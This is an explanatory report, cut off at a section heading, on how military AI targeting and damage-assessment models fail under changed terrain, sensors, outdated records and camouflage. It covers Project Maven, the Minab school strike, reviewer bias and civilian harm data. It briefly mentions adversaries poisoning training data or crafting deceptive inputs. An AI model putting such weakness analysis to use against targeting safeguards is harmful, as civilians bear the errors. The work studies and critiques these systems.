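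Scores can remain high on unfamiliar images because many classifiers only compare their classes with one another, as with the farmer's truck that got 67% for "military truck". Whether this happened in the Air Force program is unknown, but scores that are too high are dangerous in practice. Suppose an officer considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss and therefore sets a threshold of 0.9. If only a quarter of the cases scored at 90% are right, he gets three false alarms for every correct flag.

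The story is weak evidence because Simpson gave a rounded figure in a talk, with no sample size and no definition of "accurate". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can say that the angle alone caused the failure. The Air Force also found the problem in a test of an experimental program, before anyone relied on it. The case shows that confidence can be badly wrong after a change of sensor, but not how often this happens.

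The accuracy figures usually given for Project Maven also describe models from 2024 or earlier, which developers have had time to retrain or replace. In 2026, Military Times wrote in the present tense that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributes these numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

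Even the 2024 figures for Maven and the analysts may not be comparable. It is unclear from the summary whether 60% is recall, precision or the share of correct answers, or whether the analysts saw the same images under the same time limit. There is also no separate figure for analysts in bad weather, who presumably do worse too. If "overall" covers all weather, bad conditions made up 20% of the cases, and Maven's accuracy in those cases was 30%, then its accuracy in good conditions was (60 − 0.2 × 30) / 0.8, or 67.5%. On those assumptions, weather would explain only a small part of the gap between Maven and the analysts.

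Maven's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017. A week after combat trials began, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. This is higher than the 2024 figure, but the two figures may refer to different objects, cameras and definitions of a correct answer, so they do not show that Maven got worse.

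No newer official figure seems to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes separating objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", which is too vague to compare with 60% or 84%.

### Background cues in radar images

Causes are easier to establish from research than from these reports, because researchers can change one condition at a time and publish the data. Much of this research uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radio echoes recorded along an aircraft's path. The radar works at night and through cloud, which removes one source of shift but leaves others.

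For more than 25 years, researchers have tested models that recognise targets in radar images mainly on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles. US agencies collected the images on grassland in the 1990s. In the standard test, the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal for the training images and 15 degrees below for the test images. Modern models reach about 99% accuracy on this test.

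Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, repeated an old experiment with a modern network. He blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, in both training and testing, which left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Apparently, the grass around one type of vehicle differed from the grass around another in the same way in the training and test images.

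This shows that the ground contains enough information to do well on the test. It does not show that a model trained on whole images uses that information, and when Shaya trained a network with only a central square around the vehicle visible, it scored 98.5%. To find out what ordinary models use, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided each image into vehicle (V), radar shadow (S) and ground (G). They calculated the Shapley value of each region, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes to a team's result. If v is the model's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible, the value for the ground is

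⅓[v(G) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(G,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(G,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(G,V,S) − v(V,S)].

Each bracket is the change in the score when the ground is added. The fractions are weights, and the weighted sum is the average change over every order in which the three regions could be added.

Across eight models, the ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The model at 50% also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the model that depended most on the ground.

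Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. The ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness varied by class in the same way in the training and test sets. When they randomised this ratio, the ground's share fell, although large models still relied on the ground's texture.

In an earlier experiment that Shaya describes, Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the images they gave to a classifier trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. When they covered the vehicle instead, accuracy was 27%. Part of the drop to 33% may have occurred because the classifier was not trained on vehicles against a black background. Still, both studies suggest that a model can depend on the ground even if the vehicle alone would have been enough to classify it.

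### New scenes and new angles

Relying on background cues lowers a recogniser's accuracy only when the background changes, so tests on MSTAR, which has a single type of terrain, don't reveal the problem. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark to test such changes. They flew a drone carrying radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and trained several recognisers under various conditions. The table gives the accuracy of the two that did best when conditions were not deliberately changed. One, SARATR-X, was first trained on a large collection of radar images, and the other, ConvNeXt, on ordinary photographs.

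| Difference between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None: random split | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Looking down at 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Vehicle seen from new sides | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| New radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| New polarisation | 83.1% | 84.6% |

Guessing would give 2.5%, so even the worst results are far better than chance. The other methods also did badly on new scenes, and the best reached 33.6%.

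Some of these differences probably look larger or smaller than they are. Shaya points out that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so leakage through the random split probably inflated the 96%. The training set for open ground was also less than a third the size of the one for the random split. The result for polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) is probably too favourable, because the radar records all four polarisations on each flight and the model had already trained on images of the same vehicles in the same places.

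Shaya tested whether the background caused the still unexplained drop of nearly 80 points. He trained networks on whole images, on only a square around the vehicle, or on images with that square blacked out.

| What the network saw | Scenes it trained on | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been causing some of the network's errors there. But accuracy still fell by 64 points without it, which means most of the loss came from something else, and an army that cut the background out of its images would solve only a small part of the problem. The square still contained some ground, because it measured 80 by 80 pixels and the typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45 by 45. Buildings and trees in the new scenes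 can also hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes to the vehicle's.

Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem either. With the vehicle removed from the images, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt on the two standard tests, so it had learned more from the background. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% in Shaya's experiment and ConvNeXt scored 22.8%, but Liu and colleagues found that SARATR-X did better. Training details evidently affect which model performs better.

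To test the effect of sensor angle, Shaya trained each network on 230 images per vehicle type and varied only the angles at which the radar had taken them. Accuracy depended mainly on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The Air Force recogniser's change from an oblique to a near-vertical view may have been a gap of this size or larger, though that system used different sensors and targets.

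Adding angles did not help when the number of images stayed fixed. Networks trained at 30 degrees alone scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, while networks trained on the same number of images split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%. The result might be different with extra images for each new angle, but Shaya did not test that.

His last experiment used training data like the image library an army probably has, which covers most vehicles from most angles but has a few gaps. He trained networks on all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees and on 30 of them at 60 degrees as well, then tested them on the other ten at 60 degrees. The networks recognised those ten 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. They assigned 89.5% of the images to one of the 30 types they had trained on at 60 degrees, apparently because they had learned to associate steep views with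 those types.

In a targeting system, enemy vehicles may be the types with training images from every angle, because intelligence agencies photograph them that way. If developers filmed a civilian vehicle only from low angles, the network could then mistake it for an enemy one when the drone climbs. Shaya calls such errors confident, but he reports only which class the network chose, not its confidence.

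His paper is a single-author preprint, though the code is public and he ran each experiment with three random seeds. Both benchmarks also require the model to identify the exact vehicle type. A model that only has to tell trucks from tanks would probably lose less accuracy, so none of these percentages predicts how a system would perform in the field.

### Damage models in new disasters and in Ukraine

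After a strike, analysts look at images to judge whether the target is destroyed. A model that does this badly can cause aircraft to return to a target that is already destroyed, or can classify a working radar station as destroyed. Public research on such models comes mainly from disaster relief, where many developers train on xBD, a set of satellite images of more than 800,000 buildings before and after 19 disasters.

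*Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) applied models trained on xBD to two other disasters. The results for the unmodified model are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Hurricane Ida | Turkey earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding buildings | 89.0 | 84.0 |
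| Recognising undamaged buildings | 90.2 | 97.1 |
| Minor damage | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Major damage | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| Destroyed | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| Four damage levels combined | 20.0 | 0.02 |

The model could still find buildings in the new places but could hardly grade the damage. The combined score of 0.02 exaggerates how badly it did in Turkey, because the score is a harmonic mean, 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which goes to zero if any one of its four parts does. The F1 of 97.1 for undamaged buildings is less impressive than it looks, because a model that calls every building intact would score 97.4 if 95% of buildings are intact.

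Several kinds of shift occur together. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes a change in the proportion of damaged buildings from a change in what damage looks like, and notes that the two interact. If an earthquake damages more buildings than a flood and damages them differently, engineers cannot correct for the new proportion by assuming that damage looks the same as before. The winning team in a recent competition had the same problem. According to *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026), the team found that performance varied markedly across disaster types and sorted the images by type before training.

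War damage also differs from disaster damage. A shell may burn out a flat through one wall and leave the roof, the part a satellite sees, almost intact. In *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2024) tested whether disaster models work on war damage. They applied four networks from the winning entry in a competition based on xBD to Mariupol, Ukraine, using images from July 2021 and August 2022 and labels for 6,310 buildings. They tried the networks unchanged and also trained networks on part of the city, always testing on a held-out quarter of the area.

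The best reported F1 scores are 69% with two damage classes and 59% with three. That is useful for directing aid to the worst-damaged districts, but weak for a decision about one building. The test was also fairly easy. An existing map supplied the building outlines, so the networks did not have to find them. The networks were also trained on three quarters of Mariupol, so the training and test images showed the same city's architecture and came from the same satellite and season. The scores do not measure how well the networks would perform in Kharkiv or Gaza.

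The labels may also account for some of the errors. About 2,400 labels came from a UN analysis of images taken no later than May 2022, but the networks classified an image from August. A network could therefore correctly classify a building hit in June as damaged and still be marked wrong.

People mapping damage in a new war also have no labelled examples from it with which to choose between versions of a model. *BRIGHT* (2025) describes this problem for disasters, where the version that does best on past events is often not the best on a new one. Lockfisch and colleagues found much the same with medical images, even without a change of place.

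### Out-of-date records: the school in Minab

Data can also go out of date before they reach any model. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

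The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019, a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

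Others looked at the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that the images targeting staff used were about seven years old and did not show the school. However, the walls and the pitch were already visible on commercial images by early 2019, seven years before the strike. The staff may have used an older or less detailed image, or they may have failed to recognise what the image showed, but the public accounts do not establish which.

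The entry "Revolutionary Guard facility" was an input whose meaning had changed, one of the shifts described above. Even a model that processed the entry correctly would have classified the school as a military site. A test with labels from the same database would not have revealed the problem.

A single outdated entry is enough to put a school on a target list, and even a low rate of change produces many outdated entries when the list is long. If 1% of listed sites changed their use each year (an invented rate) and nobody updated the entries, 93.2% (0.99^7) would still be correct after seven years. In a list of 1,000 targets, about the number the US hit in the first 24 hours, 68 entries would be wrong, though not all of those sites would necessarily have become civilian.

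Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the site was entered into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

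In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave a different emphasis. Its sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They said the compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. He is guessing, as no one has shown that such a check was run.

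The language model's role is also disputed. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that such models scan and summarise documents and cannot yet make targeting decisions. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school.

Nobody has publicly shown that an error by a predictive model caused the strike. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. The reports do support the explanation that a record was out of date and people failed to check it. Software may have contributed without making an error, by ranking a wrong entry highly, reducing hours of staff work to minutes, or giving people the false impression that it had checked something.

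To decide between these possibilities, investigators would have to say what data Maven received about the site, which models processed them, what those models returned and what the staff saw on their screens. The Pentagon has not released its report, although officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for months.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One unnamed person told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. No figures are public for how many outdated entries it misses or how many correct ones it flags. The function can compare an entry only with information that reaches it, so the analyst's 2019 note would have helped only if someone had first connected the system that held it to Maven.

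## How opponents, human reviewers and past strikes affect results in use

Snow, a new sensor or an out-of-date database lowers a model's accuracy whether or not the enemy knows the model exists. Other changes begin only when an army uses the model. Opponents hide from it, analysts accept or reject its output, and each strike leaves a record that developers may use to train the next version. Test data collected beforehand can't capture these changes.

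### Opponents adapt

Automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are still camouflaged, according to Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose semi-autonomous drones fly against Russian forces (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026). He gave no counts, so this is an experienced user's estimate. He also said that automatic targeting is effective in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged.

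Unlike bad weather, camouflage appears when and where opponents choose, so they can make the model's worst conditions the most common ones. Suppose a detector misses 10% of trucks in the open and 80% of trucks under nets or trees. If 10% of the trucks in the test were under cover, it missed 17% overall. If the enemy then hides 70% of its trucks, the detector misses 59%, although its error rate in each condition is unchanged.

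Decoys lower a model's precision. A model might flag 16 of the 20 real rocket launchers in an area, along with 10 other objects, which gives a precision of 62%. If the enemy then puts out 40 dummy launchers and the model flags 24 of them, precision falls to 32%. Recall is still 80%, so an army that tracked only recall would miss the drop in precision.

Changes in opponents' habits matter most for models that score people. Suppose 40 of the 50 members of an armed group change their SIM cards every week, and so do 10 of the 950 other people in the district. A person with this habit has an 80% chance of being a member. Once the group suspects that the army looks for the habit, all but five of the 40 members stop. The ten other people don't know that anyone is watching, so they carry on. They now make up two thirds of the people with the habit, which makes the model more dangerous for civilians.

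ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from a US advocacy group, warns that opponents can also tamper with training data or craft inputs that deceive a model. Hiding hampers the enemy too, because fighters who give up their phones communicate more slowly and a launcher that stays under a net is not firing. A model that finds fewer targets may therefore still be useful to the army, though its old recall figure no longer applies. Nets and dummies also fool human analysts, so a fall in the model's accuracy doesn't by itself show that people would do better.

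### How much a reviewer helps

Armed forces usually respond to concerns about model errors by saying that a person checks the output. Suppose a model flags 1,000 vehicles and 200 of them are not targets. If analysts reject half of those 200 and keep all the real targets, they accept 900 vehicles, of which 100 are not targets. Their review substantially reduces the share of errors, from 20% to 11%.

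Analysts may catch more or less than half of the model's mistakes, depending on which kinds it makes. In the table below, they catch 90% of easy mistakes, such as flagging a hay wagon, and 10% of hard ones, such as flagging a civilian truck of a type the military uses.

| Model | Easy mistakes | Hard mistakes | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes evenly mixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
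| Mistakes mostly hard | 20 | 180 | 36 | 164 |
| Evenly mixed, then retrained to remove easy mistakes | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The same analysts catch half of the mistakes in the top row but fewer than a fifth in the middle row, where the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for them. The bottom row is the most awkward for a programme office, because retraining has halved the model's wrong flags, which would look excellent in a test, but has reduced the number that get past the analysts only from 100 to 90.

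Analysts and models may well err on the same cases, for example because both rely on the same blurred image or phone records. The system also influences how the analyst sees the case before a person formally authorises the attack. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes an analyst who receives a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians already attached.

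The time analysts have to review each flag also matters. Ten analysts working eight hours each have 96 minutes per flag if there are 50 flags a day, but less than five minutes if there are 1,000. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as machine learning makes predictions cheaper, good data and clear judgment become more valuable. If an army buys the predictions without adding analysts, each target gets less human judgment.

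### Experiments on machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when there is evidence that it is the more reliable source. Aversion can be just as deadly as over-reliance. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

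In one large study, military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). More detailed information eliminated the gap. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The Journal of Conflict Resolution published the study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), online in July. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations.

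Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and he warns against treating a single study as conclusive. The published summaries give the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much aversion would matter in a headquarters.

A lower approval rate also doesn't mean that reviewers are better at spotting mistakes. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and a sceptical officer rejects 30 at random, he will on average approve 56 correct ones and 14 wrong ones. Fewer strikes hit the wrong people, but only because there are fewer strikes, and 20% of those approved are still mistakes. To measure whether people catch errors, an experiment needs cases with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong.

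Kahn and colleagues used a design closer to this, in which each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Participants showed automation bias if they gave up a correct answer because of an algorithm's bad advice, and algorithm aversion if they kept a wrong answer despite its good advice. In May 2025 the team tested 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.

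The cadets' training or the kind of person West Point admits may explain that. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training was responsible. Only 236 of the 529 cadets they contacted finished the survey, and these volunteers may have been more careful than the rest. None of them had other targets waiting.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In an army, trust would probably grow over months of mostly correct output, which a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce.

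Soldiers can therefore distrust software in an experiment and still approve its output quickly in a war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* cites an Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target, though Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. If the officer was right, he may have worked that quickly more because of his orders than because he trusted the software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, that people who can blame the software for a mistake will have less reason to avoid making one.

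### What an army learns from its own strikes

After a strike, an army may learn something about the vehicle it hit, but usually not about the vehicles the model didn't flag. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded answer. A model trained on such data can make errors that are easy to miss.

The clearest demonstration is a medical study, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026). It examined models that use electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients whose heart muscle suddenly gets too little blood. Doctors can confirm this only with an invasive test, and they choose whom to test. Three models trained on tested patients scored a random tested patient who needed treatment above one who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested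 patients, the models scored those who had a serious heart event within 30 days above those who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time. Part of this drop may be due to the different outcomes the team had to use for the two groups, but a figure below 50% means that the models more often ranked patients who had an event below those who didn't.

Here is how that can happen, moved to a road. Of 10,000 ordinary-looking vans, 200 carry weapons, and nothing in the images gives them away. Analysts investigate a van only after a tip from an informant, so they investigate 160 of the 200 armed vans (80%) and 392 of the other 9,800 (4%). In Schubert and colleagues' formula, the odds among investigated vans are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two investigation rates:

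(200 / 9,800) × (0.80 / 0.04) ≈ 0.41, or a probability of 29%.

A model trained on the investigated vans estimates a 29% chance that a van like this carries weapons. The true figure is 2%, and among the vans nobody investigated it is 0.4%. The informant's tip is not among the model's inputs, so the model links the higher risk to the van's appearance. If only 20% of investigated lorries carry weapons, it will also rank every ordinary van above every lorry.

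Schubert and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with perfectly estimated probabilities, so a lack of data was not the cause. The models worked when doctors tested patients at random. As testing became strongly targeted, models trained on the broad diagnosis did much worse on untested patients, while models trained only on forms of the disease visible in the ECG remained informative.

In targeting, the strike itself can also corrupt the label. The following numbers are invented.

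1. A model flags 100 men as members of an armed group. In fact 70 are members and 30 are not.
2. The army attacks all 100 and does not look into men with lower scores.
3. Staff record each dead man as a member unless they receive evidence that he wasn't. They learn of five mistakes, perhaps because families complain.
4. According to the records, the model was right 95% of the time, although the true figure is 70%.
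5. Developers add the 95 "confirmed" members to the training data. About a quarter of them, 25 men, were not members, and the next version gives higher scores to people who resemble them.
6. Officers trust a model with a 95% record, so they lower the threshold or spend less time on each review, and the cycle starts again with more names.

It is not publicly known whether any army retrains targeting models on strike records like this. The NSA team behind Skynet did something similar on a small scale when it described a journalist with a high score as a member of al-Qaeda.

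### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

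The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of vehicle detection would count no error. People then decided that the vehicle was hostile, though they might never have considered it without the detection. Developers who accepted the military's account would archive the footage as a success, while those who believed Barakat would label it as a civilian car near a raid, a kind of example the training data need more of. Nobody has said publicly whether developers used the footage.

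### Random checks

A random sample avoids selective labels because the cases aren't chosen by how suspicious they look. In the example of the model that flagged 100 men in a district of 10,000, independent checkers examine a random 50 of them before any attack. The checkers don't see the scores, and they use evidence that the model didn't have. They will find about 35 members, which matches the model's true precision of 70%.

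They also examine 200 men chosen at random from the 9,900 the model did not flag. Each of the 200 represents 49.5 men, so if they find two members, the model probably missed about 99 and its recall is about 41%. The 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 17% to 72%, because they found only two members, but strike records alone would have given no estimate. Developers can also add these 250 men to the training data if they give the unflagged men more weight.

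An army needs to check whether a man is a member before it strikes him, because once he is dead it can't question him and has an interest in finding that he was one. Random checks also take a lot of time, and an analyst with two hours to spare will usually choose a suspicious case over a random one. When the target is a person, there may be no independent evidence to find. Where checks are feasible, an army has to repeat them for as long as it uses the model, because opponents will keep changing how their members appear in the data.

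### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Outside researchers can count deaths from strikes, but they cannot see a model's errors. In November 2026, Shabibi published an analysis with The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

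| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rise in the number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

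The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The direction of the change also depends on which periods are compared. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars counts by presidency: at least 134 alleged civilian deaths in 276 actions under Trump's first administration, and at least 59 in 67 actions under Bush and Obama. That is 0.49 alleged deaths per action under Trump, down from 0.88. These counts include ground raids and cover different years, so they don't refute Shabibi's comparison.

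Much besides Maven changed in 2017. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also relied more on contractors. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 US and coalition air operations in four countries, which also linked civilian casualties to the rules for approving strikes.

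The organisation collecting the data also changed partway through the "after" period. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Airwars then revised the older data. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars' count of US attacks since 2007 was 40% higher than the Bureau's earlier estimate. Airwars rates an allegation of civilian harm as "fair" if it has at least two credible sources and US action in the area was likely or confirmed. This standard is reasonable, but a monitor that searches more thoroughly will find more cases.

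Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He writes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Citing Manson's book, he reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. But developers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so Somalia may not have been new terrain for the models.

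His data therefore don't show that Maven caused any of the deaths. They count against the claim that it made the campaign safer, because the effect of the looser rules would have had to mask any large benefit. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, is well supported.

### The case that AI can reduce harm

Civilians often die because planners didn't know they were there or mistook them for someone else. Software that combines more sources faster could prevent some of those deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir engineers' demonstration of software that looks for civilians in and near buildings proposed as targets. It also quotes David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, who said planners told him in 2015 that approving a strike on the Islamic State in Syria could take over 45 days. The fighters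 could kill people during such a delay.

Both examples are weak evidence. A demonstration shows what the software does with data its maker selected. The forty-five days measure delay, and some of that time may have gone into checks that kept civilians alive. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and the Israeli military says its tools reduce mistakes, but neither has published figures that an outsider could check. The Vincennes case is better evidence that a machine can be right when a frightened crew is wrong, but it is a single case, and the system was not a modern learned model.

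Critics argue that more accurate software can still lead to more mistakes, because the number of mistakes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. Two researchers at the Open University of Israel calculate that if AI cut the error rate by 90% but multiplied the number of targets by 300, there would be 30 times as many wrong identifications, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة إسرائيلية*. Their numbers are illustrative. The former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kochavi did describe a rise from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 in a single day in 2021, but he was counting targets that the system produced, and an army doesn't attack all of those.

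Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany extend the argument to lawful strikes. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allowed because they could not find or process more. Software removes that limit, so destruction could grow greatly even if every attack were legal. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI helped Israel kill more Palestinians than ever before, partly by making mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

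The disagreement depends largely on what an army would have done without the software. More accurate software saves lives if the army would otherwise have bombed as much with worse information. But if the army would have run out of targets, even accurate software may lead to more deaths. Shereshevsky calls this an open question and says his argument about restraint is theoretical.

### Why nobody has a controlled comparison

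To isolate AI's effect on strike results, researchers would need to compare similar strikes planned with and without it, under the same rules and in the same period. But commanders don't assign software at random. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars, so the military may have introduced the tool where it tolerated more risk. In Gaza, the Israeli army expanded its use of AI and widened its definition of a target at the same time. The Minab school strike has been the subject of a detailed Pentagon investigation, but the public still can't tell what the software contributed.

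Small samples also make it hard to tell whether AI reduces civilian harm. If AI cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20% to 15%, the improvement would be valuable, but researchers would need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Shabibi's four years of data from Somalia contain 217 strikes in total.

The Pentagon is in the best position to make the comparison because it can find out which strikes used Maven, but its own data on outcomes are getting worse. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that it has cut civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database. Military Times cites a Politico report that US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties went from ten people to one. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp,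 2026) reports that US forces carried out at least 104 airstrikes there in the first eleven months of 2026, and that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments for Somalia in 2025.

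## Methods for checking that a model is fit for a given use

An army can check whether a model suits a particular job without comparing whole campaigns. Engineers call this work assurance, which means producing evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. Assurance can start months before the model is used and must continue for as long as anyone relies on its output.

In a hypothetical case, a recogniser finds military trucks in drone video, and an analyst examines every vehicle it flags. Officials approved it for use in a desert, where it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. A headquarters now wants to use it in a wooded region in winter.

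The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes many of the methods for checking that a model is fit for a given use, and covers testing done while engineers can still change the system. Companion frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), dated 2024, divide the work into tests of the model by itself, the model inside a larger system, the system with its users, and the whole system in operational use.

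### Writing down the use and its conditions

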